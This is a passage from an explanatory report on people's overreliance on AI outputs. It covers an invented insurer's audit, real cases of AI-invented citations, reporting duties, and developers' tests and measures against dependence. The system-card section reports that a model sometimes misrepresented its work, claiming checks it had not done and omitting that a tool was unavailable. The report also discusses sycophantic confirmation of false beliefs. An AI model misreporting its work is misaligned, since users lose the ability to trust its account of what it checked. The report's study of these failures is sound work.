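Up to about 120 of the 12,000 past files (1%) may still contain an error of the same kind, though the true number may be zero. If there were 120, a random sample of 300 would miss them all only about 5% of the time.

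A smaller number of errors could easily escape the sample. If 24 other files had the wrong date, the auditor would have about a 54% chance of finding none of them. Lowering the ceiling to 12 files would mean checking about 2,650 files, which would take nearly 180 hours. To be 95% sure that none remained, the insurer would have to check 11,400. These figures assume that the auditor notices every wrong date she sees. If she notices only four in five, the ceiling after checking 300 files rises to about 150.

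The suspected cause narrows the insurer's search to the 600 of 12,000 files that contain more than one policy schedule, and checking all 600 takes 40 hours. The auditor should begin with refused claims, because those claimants may still be owed money. If the policy system stores cover dates in machine-readable form, a program could compare them with every summary, which might make most of the manual checking unnecessary. A program would be less help with a missing surveyor's report.

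If the search of the 600 files finds 24 more wrong dates, the random sample is still useful, because the insurer could be mistaken about the cause. About 285 of the 300 sampled files came from the other 11,400, and none had a wrong date, so the ceiling for those files is still about 120 wrong dates. Instead of recording "no further cases", the insurer should therefore record that it found and corrected 24 further errors and can't rule out up to about 120 others.

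### The cause, the control and the restart

The investigator needs to find out why the tool was wrong and why nobody noticed. In the invented case, the tool confused two documents. Nobody noticed because the insurer chose which files to check based on their length and the claimant's history, and this was a short file from someone who had never claimed before. Telling the handler to be more careful would not change how the insurer chooses files to check.

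The insurer instead adds every file with more than one policy schedule to its compulsory checks. That is about 100 files a month, which at three minutes each takes five hours and costs £150. It could also require handlers to open the current policy before refusing any claim on the grounds that cover has lapsed.

Before the insurer uses the tool on these files again, handlers should work through copies of closed claims with wrong dates planted in the summaries. If the supplier says it has fixed the fault, the insurer should test the new version on the 25 files it already knows about and on others the supplier has not seen, since the fix might work only on the known files. The risk manager should have to agree to the restart, because the head of claims has a settlement target to meet.

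### Three documented cases

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system behind a welfare compliance scheme. In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that shortly before delivering the work, its team had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The final report, dated July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages.

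Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against its sources. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Searching for each title in a library catalogue would probably have exposed the invented books. A welfare academic noticed the problems, and a newspaper journalist raised them with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations and Deloitte on 22 August. Five days later the department forwarded a second query, about court cases. Deloitte's own review found more errors.

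Deloitte had set out the risks of using AI to analyse the system's code beforehand, and the department had agreed to that use. The errors came from tidying up footnotes. An assessment that covers only technically difficult uses of AI can easily miss routine ones. According to the department, Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its client department knew the nature and cause of the errors. The client also disputed this, replying that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI, and asked for a written correction.

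Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer directed a review, and the firm corrected the citations and the case summary. It also added a description of the agreed code analysis to the report's methodology, but its letter listed no similar addition about the footnotes. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. In the letters the departments released, Deloitte did not describe any lasting change to how it checks AI output.

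In Poland, the construction firm Exdrog lost a road maintenance contract over two tax rulings that nobody could find. Its bid of 15.5 million zloty (€3.66 million) was the lowest, according to Notes from Poland's *Firm excluded from Polish road tender after submitting AI-generated bid* (2025). When the roads authority asked Exdrog to justify the price, the firm sent a 280-page explanation that cited the rulings to support a lower rate of VAT. The authority initially chose Exdrog's bid.

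A rival then looked the rulings up in Poland's free public database, which neither Exdrog nor the authority seems to have done. According to the judgment of the national procurement appeal body, Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza (2025), the rival found 116 rulings from the first date Exdrog had given and 146 from the second, but neither of the two that Exdrog had quoted. Exdrog did not deny using AI and pointed out that no rule forbade it. The appeal body agreed that there was no such rule, but found that Exdrog had offered no evidence that the rulings were real. Because the VAT rate could decide whether the bid was valid, it also rejected the argument that a few false statements mattered little in such a long document.

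Besides its use of AI, Exdrog was excluded for basing its labour costs on an hourly wage of 28.10 zloty, below the legal minimum of 30.50. Its chief executive told a Polish newspaper that the firm always exercises due diligence, and announced no change to its procedures. Lynx Legal's *Success before the National Appeals Chamber in the AI case* (2026) also describes proceedings before the chamber over fictional tax rulings, in which the key evidence was a certificate from the tax information service. A good check for anyone who receives an AI-assisted bid is to ask a document's supposed author whether the document exists.

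National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes the third case, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark dispute in a federal court in New York. In June 2025 a defence lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. Repeating an AI review is a weak safeguard if no round involves opening the cited cases.

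When the court asked the lawyer to explain, he made matters worse by filing another document with a false citation, and after a warning he filed a third. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client because of his conduct. On 9 October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Eslinger (2026), in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, reports that the money goes to the lawyers who uncovered the problem.

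Outsiders found the errors in all three cases, which suggests that a complaint from outside should go straight to someone who can investigate it, even if it arrives through the press office. The cases don't prove that internal checks usually fail, because an error that a colleague catches before publication rarely ends up in a newspaper or a court judgment.

### Overreliance, model fault or neglect

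All these incidents began with a wrong output, but the model's error doesn't explain why people acted on it. An incident is purely a model fault if the people involved had no reasonable way to detect the error. Suppose the invented insurer's tool had also opened the old policy when the handler clicked on "current policy". A handler who compared the date with that document would have checked properly and still missed the error.

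In the actual flood case, the error was easy to find, but the insurer had decided that nobody needed to look for it. The overreliance was mainly the insurer's, since the handler had followed its rules. Neglect is deliberate only if someone knew a check was necessary, was able to do it and chose not to. If the handler had ticked forty checks in the log without doing them, that would be strong evidence of deliberate neglect, provided the handler had time to do them.

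The Polish chamber made a similar distinction. It excluded Exdrog for giving misleading information through recklessness or negligence, but rejected the more serious accusation of professional misconduct that called the firm's honesty into question. The chamber considered it irrelevant whether a person or an AI tool had introduced the false rulings. That makes sense for a buyer deciding whether to trust a bid, but Exdrog would need to know the source of the error to prevent another.

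What someone does after a warning can also change the explanation for an incident. The lawyer in the Flycatcher case might at first have seemed to trust his tools too much. That explanation was hard to defend after the court warned him, and the judge found that he either knew his citations were unsound or consciously avoided finding out.

National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a clearer case, also in New York, in which a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. One brief still contained a chatbot's line offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". Anyone who read the brief would have noticed that line, so the lawyer can hardly claim that a plausible output fooled him.

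Investigators already know the right answer, which makes any missed error look obvious. The hypothetical insurer can correct for this by giving five other handlers the same summary and file, under the same time limit, without telling them about the incident. If four of them also accept the wrong date, disciplining the first handler would do little to protect later claimants.

### Which outside bodies to tell

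An organisation may have to report an incident before it understands the cause. Under EU and UK data protection law, it must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An AI-drafted letter that reveals one claimant's medical details to another is probably such a breach, though a wrongly refused claim usually is not.

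Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act takes effect, in December 2027 at the earliest, deployers of high-risk systems will have to immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities, about a serious incident, such as one that causes death or serious harm to someone's health. Handling flood claims is not classed as a high-risk use, but the invented insurer may still have to report an incident to its insurance supervisor, depending on national rules.

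Contracts can impose their own reporting duties. The Department of Finance wanted details from Deloitte partly to decide whether the errors were a "Significant Event" under Deloitte's agreement with the government. Deloitte argued that the errors had no material adverse effect. An organisation that supplies AI-assisted work should therefore find out in advance which incidents its clients and liability insurer expect it to report.

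Professional bodies may also need to know about an incident. Capriel (2026), in *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*, reports that a Los Angeles judge set a lawyer's penalty one cent below the amount that would have required notice to the State Bar of California. Whatever the judge's reason, the case shows a weakness in tying reports to the size of a penalty. An employer should base its own reporting rules on the harm an error did or could have done, so that a lenient manager can't keep an incident out of the record by deciding not to punish anyone.

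The invented insurer should keep a one-page list of possible reports, with the deadline for each and the person who decides whether that report is due. The risk manager can start working through it the same day, while the auditor is still searching the files.

### How punishment affects reporting

A handler who discovers her own mistake is often the only person who knows about it. If reporting it may cost her a bonus, she can correct the file without telling anyone. In the invented flood case, the 24 further errors appeared at about four a month. If a handler had reported the first month's errors and the insurer had acted at once, it could have prevented about 20 of the 24.

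The argument for leniency rests more on reasoning than on measurement, since none of these cases tests whether milder treatment leads to more reports. Government Communications illustrates the argument, but does not prove it, with an invented team that is too afraid of personal consequences to question its manager's staffing cuts. A fair objection is that claimants may reasonably expect someone to answer for a serious mistake.

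The fictional insurer could promise not to discipline anyone for accepting an AI error if they report it within a day of discovering it. The promise would not cover false records, concealment or ignoring an earlier warning. Handlers could also report to the risk manager in confidence, although the insurer can't guarantee anonymity in a team of ten. Managers need similar protection, because a head of claims who loses her bonus whenever her team reports an incident has a reason to classify incidents as something else.

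If the promise works, the number of reports will probably rise at first. A board that treats the rise as a sign of worsening performance may make people afraid to report again, so it should compare the number of reports with the audited error rate. If reports double while the error rate stays the same, the insurer is most likely learning of a larger share of its mistakes.

### What incident counts leave out

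Public databases collect incidents across many organisations, but they can't show how common overreliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues screened 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database. These were AI failures of every kind, and only some involved overreliance. They had three language models rate each incident, and counted it as overreliance only if all three agreed. One member of the team then validated the ratings.

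The study found that overreliance made up a sustained share of reported incidents over the past decade while the number of such incidents grew. Neither result is a rate of overreliance. Calculating one would require knowing how many wrong AI outputs people received and how many they accepted, including those that nobody reported. The claims team in the invented example misses 60 errors a month, and probably none would reach a public database. Reporting also depends on what journalists find interesting, and the requirement that three models agree may have excluded doubtful cases.

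Counts of court cases have the same limits. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a database of decisions about AI-invented content in court documents. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports about 712 decisions by late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reports more than 1,300 by April 2026. More lawyers may be filing false citations, but judges and opponents have also learned to look for them.

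beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces Charlotin's warning that his database does not cover all fake citations. It omits fake cases that no judge writes about, as well as the many filings in which a lawyer used AI and checked the result. Both databases are more useful as collections of examples. The hypothetical insurer could search them for mistakes its own tool might make and plant similar ones in its next test.

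## How AI developers deal with overreliance among their users

Companies that build chatbots can change a product for all its users at once, but they rarely find out whether someone accepted a wrong answer. Most of the tests described here therefore examine what the model writes. OpenAI and Anthropic have also searched real conversations for signs that people rely on a chatbot in ways that could harm them. Such signs were rare, but even a rare problem affects many people when a chatbot is popular.

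### What a developer can see

Unlike an employer, a developer can't train its users or lighten their workload. It also seldom knows what they will ask for, which could be anything from a recipe to a drug dose.

Suppose a customer of the invented insurer asks its chatbot whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The chatbot wrongly tells her that it doesn't, and she thanks it and never makes a claim. The conversation looks successful in the log. If an imaginary developer's chatbot gave 100 million answers a day, 2% of them wrong, and users reported one wrong answer in a thousand, the developer would hear about 2,000 of its two million daily errors, and most of those would probably be the obvious ones.

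The same mistake can also affect many organisations at once. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) gives the example of several banks using GPT-4 to think about economic risks. Similar answers could lead the banks to similar decisions and create a risk to the whole financial system. A bank that reviewed only its own decisions would probably not notice this risk.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and the results of its safety tests. GPT-4's card had a section on overreliance, which OpenAI said occurs when users "excessively trust and depend on the model". OpenAI expected the problem to grow as models improved, because users would trust them more and find their mistakes harder to detect.

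OpenAI's main remedies for overreliance on GPT-4 were documentation and cautious language from the model, but it wrote that success depended especially on the companies building products with GPT-4. It asked them to explain the model's limits, tell users to evaluate its output critically and avoid implying that it was human. That was reasonable, since those companies knew more about their users, but it left much of the work to businesses that had not built the model.

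OpenAI also warned that its early studies suggested hedging might lead people to trust the model because it seemed careful, and that they might pay less attention to hedges over time. The later experiments in which plain hedges reduced overreliance don't rule out these effects, because each participant saw only a few answers.

In 2024 OpenAI turned to emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model could answer speech in about a third of a second on average, similar to a person in conversation. The card's section on emotional reliance, quoted in the Inquirer article *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024), reports that some early testers used language that might indicate they were "forming connections with the model".

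In 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it promised to include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's new flagship model, describes a test in which software plays a user who is growing attached to the chatbot. The conversation develops according to the model's replies, and OpenAI measures the share of replies that comply with its policies. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the scores do not estimate how often the model fails with ordinary people.

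Other tests in the Astra card measure traits that make overreliance more or less dangerous. One uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. This is useful progress, but users only report errors they notice, so the test will tend to leave out the errors that people accepted, which matter most for overreliance.

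The card also covers false accounts of the model's own work. When OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a web search but made the search tool unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have checked something it hadn't. Astra's lower rates should reduce harm, because users often have only the model's account of whether it checked its work. But the tests can't show whether people would have caught the false claims, because nobody in them had to decide whether to believe the model.

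An insurer that searches a system card for "reliance" may find a test about relying on AI for companionship and wrongly assume that it covers mistakes in a claim summary. The insurer would still need to plant errors in summaries and check whether its staff catch them.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a framework under which the company would pause development of a model if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. The framework tracks three capabilities: offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It does not track overreliance, which product teams have to address through ordinary reviews, using Microsoft's separate framework on the subject.

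### Emotional reliance and OpenAI's figures

People can enjoy talking to a chatbot without being harmed, but OpenAI is concerned about those who show signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. This might include someone who drops a friend because the chatbot is easier to talk to, but it would not include someone who uses the chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with that friend.

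In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It said these were initial estimates that might change materially as its methods improved.

Detecting anything this rare is difficult, because even a good detector makes mistakes. If 100 in every 100,000 users are unhealthily attached, the true rate is 0.1%, but a detector that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 70 others would report 150, or 0.15%. A detector that wrongly flagged nobody but found only half of the attached users would also report 0.15% if the true rate were 0.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, but it does not publish the detector's error rates, so the 0.15% could be too high or too low.

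A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people appear every week. If they do, the problem is lasting dependence. If different people appear each time, many may be recovering after a bad week.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with this work by writing model answers, rating the chatbot's replies and advising on the company's approach. Their involvement is good evidence about the quality of the replies, but much weaker evidence about how many people are attached to the chatbot. OpenAI does not describe any outside check of the 0.15% figure.

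OpenAI also reported how much its latest update had improved the model's replies on emotional reliance, using three measures:

| Measure | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in real conversations that did not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines | GPT-5 as released in August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Replies that followed the guidelines in an automated test of over 1,000 hard conversations | The previous GPT-5 | From 50% to 97% |
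| Undesired replies among 507 that clinicians rated | GPT-4o | 42% fewer |

The comparisons use different models and conversations, so the figures can't be ranked directly. The clinicians' result is the least favourable, and it deserves the most weight because they judged the replies themselves. Agreement between clinicians ranged from 71% to 77% across the three topics they rated, which also included suicide and severe mental illness. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company's tests are new and may change.

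### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The broadest evidence on how people rely on a chatbot comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

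A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

- **Distorted beliefs.** The chatbot confirms a delusion, for example, or invents information.
- **Distorted value judgements.** The user relies on the chatbot to decide what is right or who is a good person.
- **Distorted actions.** The user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

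In the analysis, a small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of potential harm. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Where the potential for harm was moderate or severe, the model checked for signs that harm had followed, such as regret. Software then grouped and summarised similar conversations so that researchers could study the patterns without reading people's messages.

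| Kind of potential harm | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of harm. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

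Even a small percentage of a chatbot's users or conversations can involve many people. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found, about 76,000 of those would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. They also cite an October 2025 figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If OpenAI's 0.15% was accurate, that would be about 1.2 million people a week.

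OpenAI's rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts users and Anthropic counts conversations. Anthropic found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, or 0.083%. If every user had ten conversations a week and each flagged conversation came from a different person, 0.83% of users would be affected. If the affected users instead showed severe attachment in all ten of their conversations, 0.083% would be.

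The study also has limits that affect its headline rates. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Moderate risk of distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated 5% of those as severe, those errors would make up more than a quarter of the cases rated severe. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

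*Who's in Charge?* appeared as a poster at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Outside researchers can apply the published prompts to other chatbots, but they can't easily repeat the analysis on Anthropic's private data.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. People appeared to adopt a false belief with the chatbot's help in 0.048% of conversations, and to act against their own values in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and the summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

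The study does not measure overreliance in the way a test with planted errors would. A person could accept a wrong date from Claude without fitting any of the researchers' categories, and someone else could let it write a love letter and be delighted with the result. The study does suggest how the two kinds of reliance may be linked. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that emotional attachment could also make people rely on a model more for factual tasks, though they consider this an open question. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual harm were more common among users who were attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. This is a correlation, and people already in difficulty may be more likely to become attached to a chatbot or treat it as an authority.

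Most users in these conversations sought the AI's judgement themselves, rather than being manipulated into relying on it. They asked "What should I do?" or "Am I wrong?", and usually accepted the reply. Anthropic concludes that making its models less sycophantic is necessary but will not be enough, because what people ask for is also part of the problem.

### What developers change

Training the model is the developer's most powerful tool against overreliance because it affects every user without requiring them to read a warning. In an example from OpenAI, a user writes that they prefer talking to AI to talking to real people. The chatbot gives a friendly reply, says it should supplement the good things other people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations easier. OpenAI has also trained its models not to affirm beliefs that have no basis in reality.

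Training works less well when the problem emerges gradually. Anthropic says that its safeguards mostly operate on individual exchanges, so they can miss a pattern that builds up over weeks. In 2025, OpenAI listed long conversations among the things it needed to fix. It has since tested summaries that carry safety information forward from earlier in a conversation or from previous conversations, but it limits this work to self-harm and harm to others, so the summaries would not cover a person who slowly stops making decisions without the chatbot.

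OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. They are easy to add and leave the choice to the user, but the company published no results for them in its October 2025 account. Like other warnings, they may lose their effect with repetition. A developer could test this by showing reminders to a random half of its users, then comparing how long users in each half continue their sessions and how they feel a month later.

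OpenAI has expanded access to telephone helplines for people in crisis. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it also announced that it would send sensitive conversations to models that spend longer reasoning, and give parents more control. Referring people to other help is useful only if that help exists and they accept it. In about a quarter of the Claude conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the person's other support was absent, estranged or explicitly rejected.

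Some developers set limits on what their products should do. Microsoft gives its teams guidance on "unsupported uses", which are foreseeable uses that the company did not design or test a system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. It trains Astra not to engage in romantic role play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. These rules do not protect teenagers whom OpenAI fails to identify. In OpenAI's tests, Astra followed the company's standards for teenagers on emotional reliance better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

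Testing before release could be the strongest control, because a developer can fix a model before millions of people use it. But it only works if a bad result can delay the release. In an October 2025 post, OpenAI promised to test for emotional reliance but gave no pass mark, so a buyer can't tell whether a poor score would stop a launch or only be reported.

### The commercial incentive

A developer that sells subscriptions has an obvious reason to want people to use its chatbot more. Developers also use people's ratings to train their models, which creates a subtler problem. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

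The ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, but remained above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Those users may not have known that anything was wrong. A company that trained its model only to earn approval could therefore unintentionally make it more likely to confirm false beliefs.

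Ratings do not automatically have this effect. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will prefer, and use it to steer the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose among them. Its choices did not make harmful answers much more or less common. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model did not reliably protect users. The test used artificial prompts and an inconsistent automated grader.

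Developers can reply that overreliance is bad for business. Microsoft (2024) argues that people who misjudge what a product can do may lose trust in it and eventually abandon it. This gives developers good reason to prevent mistakes that customers discover, such as an invented court case that leads to a fine, but much less reason to prevent mistakes that nobody discovers. For example, a customer who doesn't claim for a burst pipe because of a wrong answer won't abandon the product over it if she never learns the answer was wrong.

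OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering figures that they could have kept private, which suggests that the incentive to increase use is not the only thing guiding them. But each company chose its own definitions, and either could stop publishing. Among Claude conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm increased between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say whether the cause was its models, its users or a change in who leaves ratings. Outside researchers would need access to several years of data to find out.

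Sharma and colleagues suggest training models on how people fare in the long run, as well as on their immediate approval. For instance, a developer could ask people a month later whether they still thought the advice was good. This would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people who had adopted a false belief might still answer yes.

### Is it paternalistic?

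An adult may reasonably want a chatbot's opinion on a relationship, or prefer its company to being alone. If it keeps suggesting that they see a friend, they may feel that the developer is judging their life. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings for risky conversations might reflect a real wish to defer to others, and that deference is not harmful in itself. People often defer to doctors, for example.

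False alarms strengthen the objection. In the hypothetical example above, 70 of the 150 users the detector flagged had no unhealthy attachment, so cutting off conversations with everyone flagged would needlessly punish almost half of them. Even experienced clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the chatbot's replies, so a developer can't claim there is always one correct way to respond.

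The usual reply is that some people later regret what they did, so respecting their choices means helping them decide what they want before they act. This is convincing for people who sent messages and felt at once that the words were not theirs, but less convincing for people who adopted false beliefs, because most of them expressed no regret. For them, the better argument is that nobody can choose freely based on false information, so a chatbot that refuses to confirm an imaginary conspiracy does not deprive the user of anything she was entitled to.

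The evidence that personal advice from AI helps people is also weaker than the popularity of that advice suggests. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found discernible long-term benefits to well-being. Restrictions are easier to justify if they take away little lasting benefit, though some people may have benefited far more than the average.

How much a measure interferes should depend on how certain the developer is and how serious the harm could be. A question such as "What matters most to you here?" takes a healthy user a few seconds to answer. Refusing to discuss relationships at all would burden that user far more and send some people to a less careful product. Stronger measures make sense for children and for anyone in immediate danger. Sharma and colleagues, who otherwise argue for leaving value judgements to the user, agree that safety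 should come first in an acute crisis.

### What to ask a developer

An organisation should ask these questions before it signs a contract, when the developer has more reason to answer them. If it buys through a supplier, as the invented insurer does, the supplier should get the answers from the developer. The insurer should focus on errors and model updates, while a company offering a well-being app should ask about dependence first. A developer that has never tested its product with people may still be the best choice, but the buyer will have to run its own planted-error test.

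| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong on work like ours? | Error rates on similar documents or questions, including omissions | A score on a general test |
| Do people notice its errors? | An experiment with planted errors that reports the catch rate, right answers rejected and number of participants | A notice that AI can make mistakes |
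| Does it agree with users who are wrong? | Results for the same question asked with opposite assumptions, in short and long conversations | A statement that the company trains against sycophancy |
| How many users show signs of dependence? | A definition, rates by user and by conversation, the detector's error rates and an outside check | "A very small percentage" |
| How do user ratings affect training? | A description of their role, and tests of whether training makes the model take over more decisions | High satisfaction scores |
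| What result would delay a release? | A pass mark set in advance, and an example of a release that the company changed or delayed | A list of tests |
| What should we not use it for? | A written list of unsupported uses, and settings that block them | A general disclaimer in the terms of use |
| What happens when you update the model? | Advance notice, results for the old and new versions on the same tests, and time to keep using the old one | A promise that each version is better |
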